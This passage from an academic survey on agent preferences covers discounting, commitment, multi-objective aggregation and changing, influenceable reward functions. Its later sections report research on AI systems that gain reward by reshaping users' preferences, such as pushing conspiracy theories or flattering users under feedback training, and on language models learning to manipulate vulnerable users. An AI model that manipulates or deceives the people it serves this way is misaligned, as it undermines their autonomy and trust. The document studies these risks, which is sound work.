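A pair of gambles like those over pain and admiration can test the same condition for moments instead of desires. Suppose s can repeat actions. In one gamble, a coin decides whether s delivers twice or recharges twice. In the other, s does each action once and the coin decides the order. Both have an average payoff of 7, so if s prefers the second because it likes variety, its preferences aren't additively separable.

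Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out the general condition. The hypothesis, which Richard Sutton proposed, is that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected sum of a numeric reward. Bowling and colleagues show that an agent's preferences fit this form, with rewards that depend only on the latest step, if and only if they satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and one further axiom. The utility of a course of events is then

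u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

where t is one step, h is everything after it, r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The further axiom, temporal γ-indifference, concerns two possible futures, A and B. If the same step t precedes both, the gap between them must be γ(t) times what it was without that step. A step can therefore shrink later differences but can't reverse them. If γ is 1 at every step, the rewards simply add up, and the agent has to be indifferent in tests like the one with the coin.

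Limiting s to one delivery doesn't violate this condition, because the limit restricts what s can do, not how s values it. The condition would fail if s could deliver twice but the second delivery were worthless because there was only one parcel. The designer can fix this by recording in the state whether the parcel has arrived. Bowling and colleagues point out that some reward always exists if it can depend on the entire past, since each step can receive whatever it adds to total utility. But an agent might need to remember its entire history to calculate that reward.

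### Discounting and reversals

Agents often value a payoff less the longer they have to wait for it. Hyperbolic discounting is one way to model this, and a simple version is

value = amount / (1 + delay).

Suppose r can have 5 on day 2 or 12 on day 4. Its valuations change as the dates approach.

| Day of evaluation | 5 on day 2 | 12 on day 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 1.67 | 2.4 |
| Day 1 | 2.5 | 3 |
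| Day 2 | 5 | 4 |

On day 0 r prefers to wait for the 12, but on day 2 it prefers the 5. The amounts and dates are the same, and r has learned nothing new. Its preference reverses because delay matters most when a payoff is close. A one-day wait halves the value of an immediate payoff, but extending a wait from ten days to eleven reduces the payoff's value by only a twelfth. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but takes the $100 when the hundredth day comes.

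Exponential discounting multiplies a payoff by the same factor, δ, for each day of delay:

value = amount × δ^delay, with δ between 0 and 1.

On day t, the value of the 5 divided by the value of the 12 is

(5 × δ^(2−t)) / (12 × δ^(4−t)) = 5 / (12 × δ²).

The day of evaluation cancels out, so an exponential discounter's ranking can't change as time passes, however impatient it is. On every day, r prefers the 12 if δ is above about 0.65 and the 5 if δ is below that.

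For this reason, an exponential discounter doesn't need a separate slot for the time of evaluation. With δ = 0.9, the two payoffs are worth 4.05 and 7.87 on day 0. On day 2 they are worth 5 and 9.72, which are the day 0 values divided by 0.81. Dividing both by the same factor doesn't affect any choice, so the designer can keep using the day 0 values. This doesn't work for hyperbolic discounting, because the order of the payoffs' values changes over time.

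### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

An agent that can foresee a reversal has several ways to respond. Suppose r discounts hyperbolically and on day 0 is also offered a contract to receive 10 on day 4, which it can't later exchange for the 5.

| Result | Value on day 0 | Value on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the 12 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Sign for the 10 | 2 | 3.33 |
| Take the 5 | 1.67 | 5 |

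A naive agent makes the plan it likes best now and assumes that it will carry it out. If r is naive, it turns down the contract to wait for the 12, then takes the 5 on day 2, which is the result it ranked last on day 0. Naive choice requires no model of the agent's future preferences, and it does little harm if most changes of plan come from better information. This only weakly justifies naive choice for r, because r could have predicted the reversal from its own discounting formula.

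A sophisticated agent predicts how it will choose later and plans around that. If r is sophisticated, it knows that it would take the 5 on day 2, so it signs for the 10. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) describes a television viewer with similar preferences. During a coffee break, the viewer wants to watch one episode and return to work, but will want a second after seeing the first. A sophisticated viewer therefore watches no television. Critics object that this is a poor result by the viewer's own standards, since the viewer prefers one episode to none before, during and after the temptation. Similarly, r prefers the 12 to the 10 on both days. The sophisticated agent can reply that it is making the best choice available at each moment. Since r would take the 5 on day 2, it can't get the 12 by waiting.

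A resolute agent chooses the best plan at the start and follows it even when its preferences change, so r waits and gets the 12. The philosopher Edward McClennen defends resolution when, judged by the agent's preferences at every stage, it leaves the agent at least as well off as sophisticated choice would. r meets this test because it prefers the 12 to the 10 on both days. David Gauthier proposes that an agent should keep a resolution if doing so is better than never having made it. On day 2, r values the 12 at 4 and values the 10 it would otherwise have signed for at 3.33, so on his proposal it should wait.

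The obvious objection is that r prefers the 5 on day 2. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* argues that neither defence succeeds if rationality means acting well by one's current preferences, because the best strategy by r's preferences on day 2 is one that lets it take the 5. McClennen's defence treats the agent's successive stages as partners who benefit from cooperating, but if they are separate partners, r on day 2 never agreed to the plan. Similarly, a farmer whose neighbour has harvested half his field without asking has no obvious reason to help in return. If r is instead a single agent that has changed its mind, it no longer has the preference that the plan was meant to serve.

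Gauthier replies that even while tempted, people often want to resist similar temptations in future, so a strategy of always resisting serves them better than one of always giving in. But a strategy of resisting every time except today serves the tempted agent better still. A more promising response, according to the paper, is to give up the assumption that current preferences set the standard. If the agent's deeper desires are stable and favour waiting, its preference for the 5 misrepresents them, and waiting is the best way to get what it wants. But the temporary preference isn't always the misleading one. A woman who has decided against an epidural may express what she really cares about when she asks for one during labour.

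A designer can make this choice explicit for a robot by storing a lasting desire for the larger payment separately from the discounted values and specifying which one decides when they conflict. The robot then has a standard by which taking the 5 is a mistake, but the designer is responsible for choosing the right standard.

### Preferences about possible futures

An agent's plans can also change when a possibility it had already considered becomes certain. Bowling and colleagues state an axiom, sequential consistency, that rules this out. Let h be a history that might occur, and let A and B be two ways things could continue after it. Let C be any gamble over courses of events, and let C[h → A] be that gamble changed so that A always follows h. The axiom requires that

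h followed by A is better than h followed by B

if and only if

C[h → A] is better than C[h → B].

So if r would prefer A to B after h had happened, it must also prefer to plan for A in case h happens, whatever might have happened instead. The axiom follows from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option in the same proportion never changes which is better. Bowling and colleagues think sequential consistency is much harder to reject than independence.

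Constrained Markov decision processes, in which the agent maximises one total while keeping another within a limit, violate it. Suppose r has to keep its expected number of wall scratches at or below 0.5, and there is an even chance that the main corridor will be blocked. If it is, r can squeeze through a narrow passage for a payoff of 10 and one scratch, or take a detour for a payoff of 6 and no scratches. When r plans in the morning, using the narrow passage adds only ½ × 1 = 0.5 expected scratches, so r plans to use it. Once r finds the corridor blocked, using the passage would add 1 expected scratch, which exceeds the limit, so r takes the detour.

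r had considered this situation in the morning, and neither payoff has changed. The designer could make r keep to its morning plan, as a resolute agent would. She could also replace the limit with a price for each scratch. At a price of 3, the narrow passage is worth 7 and beats the detour both before and after r sees the corridor. At a price of 5, the passage is worth 5 and loses both times.

Hyperbolic discounting causes a different kind of inconsistency, because an agent that measures delay from today uses a new ranking each day. This conflicts with the memoryless axiom, under which putting the same step before two futures never changes which is better. Bowling and colleagues take the axiom from earlier work and prove that it follows from temporal γ-indifference when the discount factors are positive. The agent r violates the axiom because it prefers 5 now to 12 in two days, but prefers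 the 12 if a two-day wait comes before both. No combination of step-by-step rewards and positive discount factors can represent those preferences.

### Combining different discount rates

A robot that serves several people can also reverse its preferences, even if none of them reverses theirs. Suppose Alice and Bob share a robot that can get each of them a payoff of 5 on day 2 or a payoff of 9 on day 4. Both discount exponentially, Alice with a daily factor of 0.5 and Bob with a daily factor of 0.9, and the robot adds up their valuations.

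| | 5 on day 2 | 9 on day 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, on day 0 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Bob, on day 0 | 4.05 | 5.90 |
| Total on day 0 | 5.30 | 6.47 |
| Alice, on day 2 | 5 | 2.25 |
| Bob, on day 2 | 5 | 7.29 |
| Total on day 2 | 10 | 9.54 |

Alice prefers the 5 on both days and Bob prefers the 9 on both days, but the robot switches from the 9 to the 5.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proves that this problem is general. No method of combining preferences can meet all of the following conditions if it ignores the past. The combined preferences must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and be dynamically consistent, meaning that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match tomorrow's preferences. The robot must be indifferent between two options whenever everyone it serves is. Everyone's preferences must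 count, and the method must work whatever those preferences are.

An earlier theorem by John Harsanyi supplies the main step in the proof. It shows that the robot's value function must be a weighted sum of the individual ones, plus a constant, with the same weights in every state. If w₁ and w₂ are the weights, γ₁ and γ₂ the individual discount factors and γ the robot's own, dynamic consistency requires

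w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ.

Since neither weight is zero, γ₁ and γ₂ must both equal γ. The conditions can therefore all be satisfied only if everyone has the same discount factor.

Pitis avoids the contradiction by letting the weights depend on what has already happened. After each step, the robot multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor. If Alice and Bob start with weights of 1, their weights on day 2 are 0.25 and 0.81. The totals on day 2 are then

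0.25 × 5 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.30

0.25 × 2.25 + 0.81 × 7.29 = 6.47,

exactly as on day 0, so the robot waits for the 9. The reward for the same result now depends on the history, but the robot needs to store only one extra number for each person.

The paper's own example is an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Play gives 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. Adding the two objectives gives these values:

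| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. But at the next step, a naive agent faces the same four values and decides to play once more. It repeats this choice forever and so follows the worst plan in the table. With weights of 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work after the first step, playing again is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68 and working is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent starts work.

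This consistency disadvantages the less patient person. After ten days, Bob's weight is about 357 times Alice's, so the robot practically ignores her, although she may care as much about that day's events as he does. More generally, a dynamically consistent agent keeps following the preferences it had at the start. Pitis considers this a strong reason not to use dynamic consistency to settle long-term policy, and proposes historical discounting, which mixes the inherited weights with current ones. In one simulation, the agent gradually comes to value occasional play. Judged by its original preferences, its plan is worth 3.200 if it keeps the original weights forever and 2.635 if it uses only current weights. With 90 per cent of the weight on the past at each update, the agent plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step. That plan is worth 3.105 by the same standard, only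 about 3 per cent less than if it had kept the original weights.

The designer could instead impose one discount rate on everyone, which would allow fixed weights. But she would have to justify overriding at least one person's preferences. Pitis leaves open whether there is an objectively correct rate.

### Commitment when opportunities vanish

In all these examples, the agent can think for as long as it likes. In practice, an opportunity may disappear while the agent is thinking, which gives it another reason to commit to a plan. Van Zee and colleagues imagine a household robot that abandons its current task whenever someone gives it a new one, and so never finishes anything. But a robot that never reconsiders may keep pursuing a goal that no longer exists.

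Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, describe a simulation for studying this trade-off, in which an agent moves around a grid and scores points by putting tiles into holes while objects appear and disappear. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version without tiles, where the agent scored by reaching holes. Researchers have since called agents bold if they finish a plan before reconsidering, and cautious if they reconsider at every opportunity. The experiments showed that commitment can improve performance, and that an agent's results depend on how fast the world changes, how much the agent knows and how reliably its actions work.

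Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* reports a replication in a more complex Tileworld, where agents also had to refuel and earned more for filling a hole with a tile of the same shape. The replication compared 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. The most committed agent did modestly better on average than the least committed one at every rate, and the difference was statistically significant except in the slowest and fastest worlds.

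The advantage was greatest at intermediate rates of change. On a scale from 1 to 60, the t statistic for the difference, which measures its size relative to random variation, rose from 1.1 at a rate of 1 to 7.0 at 20, then fell to 0.7 at 60. Pollack explains this by two opposing effects. In a slow world, the agent has few new options and enough time to consider them, so ignoring them helps little. As the pace increases, the agent loses more by stopping to think, and commitment becomes more valuable. In a very fast world, however, the agent completes so few tasks that missing a good opportunity is a serious loss. At the fastest setting, both agents scored so poorly that there was little difference to measure.

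An agent can vary how committed it is to its plans from one situation to another. Schut and Wooldridge's *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* describes an agent that decides during operation whether to reconsider. It estimates how much better its next action would be after further thought, subtracts the payoff lost to the time spent thinking, and thinks only if the result is positive. For example, if thinking loses 1 unit of payoff and has a 20 per cent chance of finding an improvement worth 8, the expected gain is 1.6 − 1 = 0.6, so the agent should reconsider. If the chance is 10 per cent, the expected gain is −0.2, so it should carry on. This agent outperformed agents with fixed policies. However, the design assumes that the agent knows the probabilities with which its world changes, and these would be hard to know outside a simulation.

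These experiments compare BDI agents only with one another. Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, wanted to know how far such agents fall short of the best possible policy, which a Markov decision process would provide. Even in the simplified Tileworld, that policy is very hard to compute. On a grid of n by n squares, the agent can be on any of n² squares, and each square may or may not contain a hole, so the number of states is

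n² × 2^(n²).

A 4 × 4 grid has 1,048,576 states, a 5 × 5 grid has 838,860,800 and a 7 × 7 grid has about 10¹⁶. The researchers put the limit for a direct solution at a 4 × 4 or 5 × 5 grid.

For larger grids they used approximations. One approximation included only the three holes closest to the agent, which reduced the number of states for the 7 × 7 grid to just under a million. Another combined four solved 4 × 4 grids into a 7 × 7 window that moved with the agent. They ran each model 20 times at each rate of change and measured the proportion of holes the agent reached before they disappeared.

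On the 7 × 7 grid, the three-hole approximation beat the BDI agent even when the BDI agent could replan without losing any time. On a 20 × 20 grid, the BDI agent did far better than the approximations when the world changed slowly. The gap narrowed at the fastest rates of change, but the BDI agent was never worse. *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention Model* (Simari and Parsons, 2011) likewise reports that the MDP agents consistently did better in small worlds but not in large ones that they couldn't solve exactly.

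The BDI agent did better on the large grid partly because it knew the location of every hole, while the agent with the moving window could see only three squares in each direction. The researchers call their approximations somewhat crude and the experiments preliminary, so a better approximation might have changed the result on the 20 × 20 grid. A grid of that size has about 10¹²³ states, too many to solve exactly.

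## Payoffs that an agent's own actions can change

An agent's own actions can change payoffs, whereas the holes in Tileworld appear and disappear whatever the agent does, and hyperbolic discounting reverses a preference without any outside influence. For example, if robot r delivers at moment 1, it drains its battery, so recharging at moment 2 becomes worth more to it. r's circumstances have changed, but it still considers a full battery good and an empty one bad.

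A change of standard, unlike a change of circumstances, makes the agent judge the same result differently. We can tell the two apart by describing a result in full, including the battery level, and comparing the agent's ratings of it before and after the action. If the rating stays the same, only the circumstances have changed.

Standards matter most for programs that serve people, because what people want can change. Suppose a program picks three videos for Sam each evening. By his present standard, a wildlife film is worth 1, while an introduction to snooker and a snooker match are each worth 0. If the program shows him the introduction, Sam becomes a fan and from then on rates each match at 3.

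### Changes that only look like new standards

Perhaps Sam was wrong about snooker. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a user who explores a range of film genres before deciding that they enjoy thrillers. If Sam has always judged videos by how much he enjoys them, and didn't know he would enjoy snooker, then the matches are also worth 3 each by his original standard once he knows the facts.

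Sam might also have a fixed preference about the order of events. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, distinguish changing preferences from preferences about how things unfold, such as wanting dessert after the main course. A reward function that scores a whole sequence can represent such a preference. In either case, one standard can score every possible evening. The case is harder if Sam's old standard, applied with full information, still gives the matches 0.

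That case is hard to identify from behaviour. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a temporary campaign on a platform led to a lasting rise in engagement. The evidence suggests that the recommender learned from what users did during the campaign and then changed what it showed them, so persuasion alone can't explain the rise. An observer who saw only the extra engagement might have wrongly concluded that the campaign had given users new tastes.

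### Which standard should score the plan?

When only circumstances change, a planner can predict the effects of its actions and score them all by one standard. When a person's standard changes for reasons the planner can't affect, the planner has to choose which standard to use. If the planner can cause the change, it can also raise its score by making the person easier to please.

| Evening | Scored by Sam's initial standard | Scored by the standard in force at each step |
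|---|---|---|
| Three wildlife films | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Introduction, then two matches | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 3 + 3 = 6 |

Of two programs that predict exactly the same events, the one that uses the initial standard leaves Sam's tastes alone, while the one that uses the standard in force turns him into a snooker fan.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, developed a model for such cases, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has states and actions, like an ordinary Markov decision process, and adds a set Θ of "cognitive states", which include anything about a person that affects their evaluations. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function,

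R_θ(s, a, s′),

which scores the step from state s to state s′ by action a. The transition probabilities cover both the world and the person:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

An action can therefore change θ as well as s. The notation also lets a designer ask how Sam would rate an evening of wildlife films if he were a fan, even if he never becomes one. Recording the time of evaluation separately from the time of performance would not be enough, because Sam's standard at moment 2 depends on what the program did at moment 1.

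Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every standard the person could come to have. Sam's case is ambiguous if he still values each wildlife film at 1 after becoming a fan. Three wildlife films are then best by his original standard, but snooker is best by his new one.

Recording Sam's standard as part of the state and writing one reward function that depends on it doesn't remove the ambiguity. Recording the parcel's arrival was enough to make a second delivery worthless, but here each step has a standard before it and a standard after it. The designer still has to decide whether to score the step by the earlier standard, which is the standard in force, by the later one, or by neither.

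### Four candidates and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table gives the four main ones, for a plan that takes H steps from time 0.

| Objective | What the program maximises |
|---|---|
| Initial standard | the sum of R_θ for each step, with θ as it was at time 0 |
| Standard in force | the sum of R_θ for each step, with θ as it is at that step |
| Final standard | the sum of R_θ for each step, with θ as it is at time H |
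| Agreement | no sum: every reachable standard must rate the plan at least as high as doing nothing |

The standard in force seems reasonable, since it judges each moment by the person who lives through it. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use it when they count clicks as they occur. Its fault is that it rewards a program for changing people. In the paper's main example, an AI system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. Leaving him alone is worth 10 per step by his original standard, and exposing him is worth −100. Once he believes the theories, each further exposure is worth 100. Over three steps, exposure therefore scores

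−100 + 100 + 100 = 100,

against 30 for leaving him alone.

The paper proves a more general result for cases with two standards, where the change is certain and irreversible. A program with a long enough horizon will cause the change if the best average reward per step is higher after the change than without it. For Sam, a horizon of two steps is enough, because the introduction and one match together score 3, while two wildlife films score 2.

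A program that looked only one step ahead would show Sam a wildlife film and leave Bob alone. But a short horizon can encourage other kinds of influence, such as clickbait, which gets an immediate click but erodes the user's trust later. Only a program that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

Scoring by the initial standard protects Sam, but it can still give a system reason to influence people. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. By his initial standard, the assistant should make him a poet and keep him one, although he would rate each later step at −10. The initial standard can also entrench whatever state a system finds a person in. If Bob already believes the conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, the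 system will keep him believing them and will draw him back if he changes his mind.

The final standard allows for hindsight, since people often understand an experience better afterwards. But it gives a program even more to gain from influencing them. Suppose the last of three wildlife films persuades Sam that such films are worth 5 each. The evening is still worth 3 under the standard in force, because the change comes only at the end, but it is worth 15 under the final standard. Carroll and colleagues see a similar incentive in the usual way of training language models on human feedback. People judge a response after reading it, so a model can gain by flattering them or hiding information.

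The agreement objective allows influence only if no standard rates the result below what would happen without the program. Suppose that without the program Sam would see three wildlife films, which his initial standard rates at 3. The snooker evening gets 0 by that standard, so the objective rules it out. If Sam had already rated matches at 2 each, but could follow them only after the introduction, the evening would score 4 by his old standard and at least 6 by his new one, assuming that a fan doesn't dislike the introduction. The program could then go ahead, even though it would turn him into a fan. The objective also rules out a plan that passes this test if another passing plan scores at least as high by every standard and higher by at least one.

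The objective is too cautious. For Bob, the only plan that passes is to do nothing. Kanwal and Tran (2026) overstate the problem in *Constructive Alignment* when they object that inaction always satisfies the objective. Inaction always passes the comparison with itself, but it is ruled out if another plan is better by one standard and no worse by the rest. Still, such plans become harder to find as the standards disagree more.

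The other four objectives have related problems. A program could use the standards a person would have developed without it, but then it would not help people improve on those standards. Its designer could forbid it to change how those standards develop, but this often leaves it with nothing to do. It could plan only one step ahead, which allows clickbait. Or its designer could pick one standard as correct, but would then have to justify the choice.

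No formula that uses only these numbers can make that choice correctly in every case. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer that can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once she is energised she wants to be nudged whenever she is tired. Her case has the same mathematical structure and rewards as Bob's. Someone who thinks the program should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone must be relying on something the model leaves out, such as whether encouraging healthy habits is a more legitimate influence than exposing someone to conspiracy theories. A designer could try to include such facts in the rewards, but would need to know which facts matter and how much.

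### Desires about future desires

The desire operator can represent what happens to Sam in more detail. At moment 1, he wants a wildlife film to be on at moment 3:

D(Sam, 1, holds(wildlife, 3)).

The program can satisfy this desire by showing the film. It can also replace the desire, by showing the introduction first, so that at moment 3 Sam wants something else:

D(Sam, 3, holds(snooker, 3)).

Both formulas can be true because they are evaluated at different times. Unlike the total of 6, a record of both formulas shows that the snooker evening satisfied a desire the program had created and left an earlier one unsatisfied.

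Sam can also have desires about what he will want. The operator accepts only fluents, so the designer needs one called fan, with an axiom that a fan desires snooker. If Sam's new colleagues all follow the game, he may want to become a fan:

D(Sam, 1, holds(fan, 2)).

Another person with the same video ratings might dread becoming a snooker fan. The snooker evening scores 0 for both people under the initial standard, but only the second has a reason to object to it.

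Reward functions could have this advantage too. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can't score a move from one standard to another, and suggest allowing them to. If Sam's initial standard gave 4 to becoming a fan, the snooker evening would score 4 by that standard, more than the wildlife films.

A desire about future desires settles which standard should count if the person has that same desire throughout. If Sam doesn't want to become a fan at moment 1, and as a fan still wishes he weren't one, then he agrees at both times that the program should have left his tastes alone. But the higher desire can change too. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to forget that instruction and order fast food. Her first request was already about her future desires, and the assistant still has to decide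 which request to follow. A still higher desire, about which requests should prevail, could change in the same way. Describing the case in terms of desires makes the conflict easier to see, but someone still has to decide which desire has authority.

Kanwal and Tran turn such higher preferences into limits on what a program may do. One limit caps how far a person's expected preferences under the program may be from those expected under a baseline, at each step and in total. If Sam's rating of snooker matches would have stayed at 0 without the program, the introduction moves it by 3. A cap of 2 per step rules out the snooker evening, but a cap of 3 allows it if the total also stays within its cap. The designer has to choose the caps, the measure of distance and the baseline, which for an educational program might be a human tutor.

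Another limit requires that the person, looking back with their final preferences, not reject what happened. By itself, this limit has the same weakness as the final standard, since a converted Sam or Bob may be glad of the conversion. The cap on influence is meant to prevent such large shifts, so the result again depends on where the designer sets the cap. Kanwal and Tran present their limits as one possible set and accept that the problem remains underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements.

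### Experiments on influence

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained language models on simulated user feedback. Its results suggest that even if only a very small fraction of users reward harmful behaviour, a model may learn to manipulate those users specifically. This supports the theoretical worry that systems learn to exploit the people they serve, though the users were simulated and the paper claims only that their feedback is plausible for some minority of real users.

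More recent experiments measure how real people's preferences change. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked participants whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI chatbot or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. The conversation also shifted preferences towards AI among participants who had originally chosen a human.

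For many participants, that shift may reflect a new view of the AI rather than a change in what they want. After talking to it, participants rated it as more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could ask participants before and after the conversation how much they value support, privacy and freedom from judgment, and check whether their answers change.

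Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose AI for personal issues rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent. (Participants could choose both.) The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among those assigned to personal topics but fell by 1.2 points among those assigned to non-personal topics. Because the assignment was random, this difference is good evidence that the content of the conversations mattered. But the study recorded only what people said they would choose, which may differ from what they would do.

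A change in preference also doesn't establish harm. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) discusses a separate report by Fang and colleagues on what seems to be the same trial. That report found no significant effects of the assigned conditions on the outcomes it measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the trial didn't randomise how much they used it, so heavier use may not have been the cause.

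In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) controlled the AI's behaviour more directly. They altered a language model's internal activations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", for example in how much it expressed simulated emotion and talked about itself. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. But sadness at the end of conversations increased over the month, and did so faster with the relationship-seeking versions.

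If a designer treats enjoyment as the payoff, the advantage of a relationship-seeking model shrinks with use, while signs of a desire to continue grow stronger. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. The trial shows that first impressions overestimate how engaging people will find such a model a month later, which matters because developers often train models on ratings of brief conversations. Because the researchers chose how warm each version was, the trial doesn't show a system learning to create attachment for its own reward.

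## Who acts, who evaluates and who benefits

When a program chooses videos for Sam, the program acts, Sam enjoys the evening or doesn't, and the designer decides whose standard to use in scoring the choice. The function payoff(a, α, t) takes only one agent as an argument. Vacura uses that argument for the performer, but an engineer could instead use it for the evaluator, by whose standard the action is good or bad, or for the beneficiary, for whom it is good or bad.

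Often the same agent acts, evaluates and benefits. According to Kuipers (2016), work in AI typically defines an agent's expected utility as its own expected discounted reward. But when robot r cares about what robot s does, different agents can have these roles. Suppose s takes a parcel up to Sam at moment 2, for which the robots' table gives s a payoff of 8. Robot r wants Sam to have his parcel and rates s's delivery at 5. If the engineer records this rating as payoff(r, deliver, 2) = 5, she contradicts the table, which gives r a payoff of 3 for making a delivery itself at moment 2.

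A function with separate arguments avoids the contradiction:

value(e, p, b, α, t) = how good it is for b, by e's standard, that p performs α at t.

The engineer can then write

value(s, s, s, deliver, 2) = 8

value(r, s, Sam, deliver, 2) = 5

value(r, r, r, deliver, 2) = 3.

The evaluator and the beneficiary need separate slots because they can disagree. If s brings Sam a box of sweets, Sam may rate the delivery at 6 for himself, while his dentist rates it at −2 for Sam.

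The extra slots give the engineer more numbers to fill in. With r, s and Sam as possible evaluators and beneficiaries, two performers, two actions and two moments, she needs 72 numbers instead of 8. She can drop a slot that makes no difference. For example, if neither Sam nor anyone else cares which robot brings his parcel, she can leave out the performer.

### Other agents' actions in games and desires

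A game's payoff function handles the performers differently. It gives each player i a number for every combination of actions, which for the two robots is

uᵢ(r's action, s's action).

The subscript indicates the evaluator, and each performer has its own place in the brackets, so r's payoff can depend on what s does. If r recharges at moment 1, its payoff might be 4 if s recharges too and 7 if s delivers, because r also values the parcel's arrival.

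This function does not specify who benefits. The extra 3 could reflect r's concern for Sam or the trip that r saves, and a theorist who follows Binmore's advice to include everything that motivates a player will include both. Sam has no payoff unless the theorist makes him a player. The function also requires many more numbers as players are added. Ten robots with two actions each have 1,024 combinations of actions and need 10,240 numbers, one per robot for each combination, compared with 20 for each moment in the three-argument function.

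A desire can name another agent's act without all these numbers. In the version of the deontic cognitive event calculus that Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning*, use, the desire operator accepts any formula, so the designer no longer has to invent a fluent for the delivery. She can write

D(r, 1, happens(action(s, deliver), 2)).

Here r is the evaluator and s is the performer. If r makes the delivery instead, this desire remains unsatisfied, though a desire that the parcel be upstairs would be satisfied. The formula doesn't specify who benefits, since r might want s to make the delivery for Sam's sake or because r wants the charger to itself.

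### Doer-relative and viewer-relative evaluation

Amartya Sen separated the performer from the evaluator in "Rights and Agency" (1982), an article about moral judgments. An evaluation is doer-relative if the same evaluator judges an act differently depending on who performs it. Suppose Sam has promised to meet his sister at the station. A neighbour might think it wrong for Sam to stay at home but all right for anyone else.

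An evaluation is viewer-relative, or evaluator-relative, if different evaluators may judge the same act by the same performer differently. Regan (1983), in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, gives the example of a morality on which Jones should give more weight to the welfare of his own children than to that of Smith's children, and Smith should do the reverse. If a doctor treats Smith's son before Jones's son, Smith may rate the doctor's choice higher than Jones does. Ethical egoism, the view that everyone should promote their own interests, has the same structure.

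Sen also considered how agents judge their own acts. In this grid, Jones and Smith rate the act of helping Tommy instead of John.

| | Jones performs it | Smith performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Jones evaluates it | 2 | 2 |
| Smith evaluates it | 1 | 1 |

The ratings are viewer-relative, because they differ within each column, but not doer-relative, because each row is constant. They also show what Sen calls self-evaluation relativity, because Jones rates his own act at 2 and Smith rates his own at 1. Regan reports Sen's proof that evaluator relativity always comes with some other kind. In this grid, that is because if both rows are constant and the two self-ratings are equal, all four numbers must be the same.

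Regan rejects the objection that, for Jones and Smith, such a morality breaks the rule that moral requirements should apply equally to everyone in the same circumstances. They have different duties if we describe their options as "help Tommy" and "help John", but the same duty if we use "help your own child" and "help the other". The rule does exclude arbitrary differences, such as telling Jones, but not Smith, to value wilderness when there is no reason to treat them differently. An engineer could apply the same test to two robots with different standards. The instruction "Serve the people on your own floor first" passes because it gives both robots the same rule.

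Regan mainly doubts that something can be morally good from one point of view and not from another. Sen compares moral evaluation to looking at Mount Everest, which may be beautiful from five miles to the south but not from five miles to the east, and says both judgments can be objectively correct. Regan replies that the mountain looks different because different patterns of light reach the two observers, but nothing similar explains how Tommy's broken leg could be worse from Jones's position than from Smith's. Regan finds it easier to understand the claim that Jones ought to care more about the leg, but considers that a different idea.

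Regan also argues that evaluator-relative goodness can't explain why an act is right. If what is good from Jones's point of view is what Jones may simply call good, he will sometimes have to say that Smith acted rightly but failed to produce the best consequences. Jones can't then explain why Smith's act was right by appealing to Smith's ranking of the consequences, because he thinks that ranking is mistaken. Regan doesn't believe Sen intended this reading, but argues that the problem recurs on the other two readings he considers.

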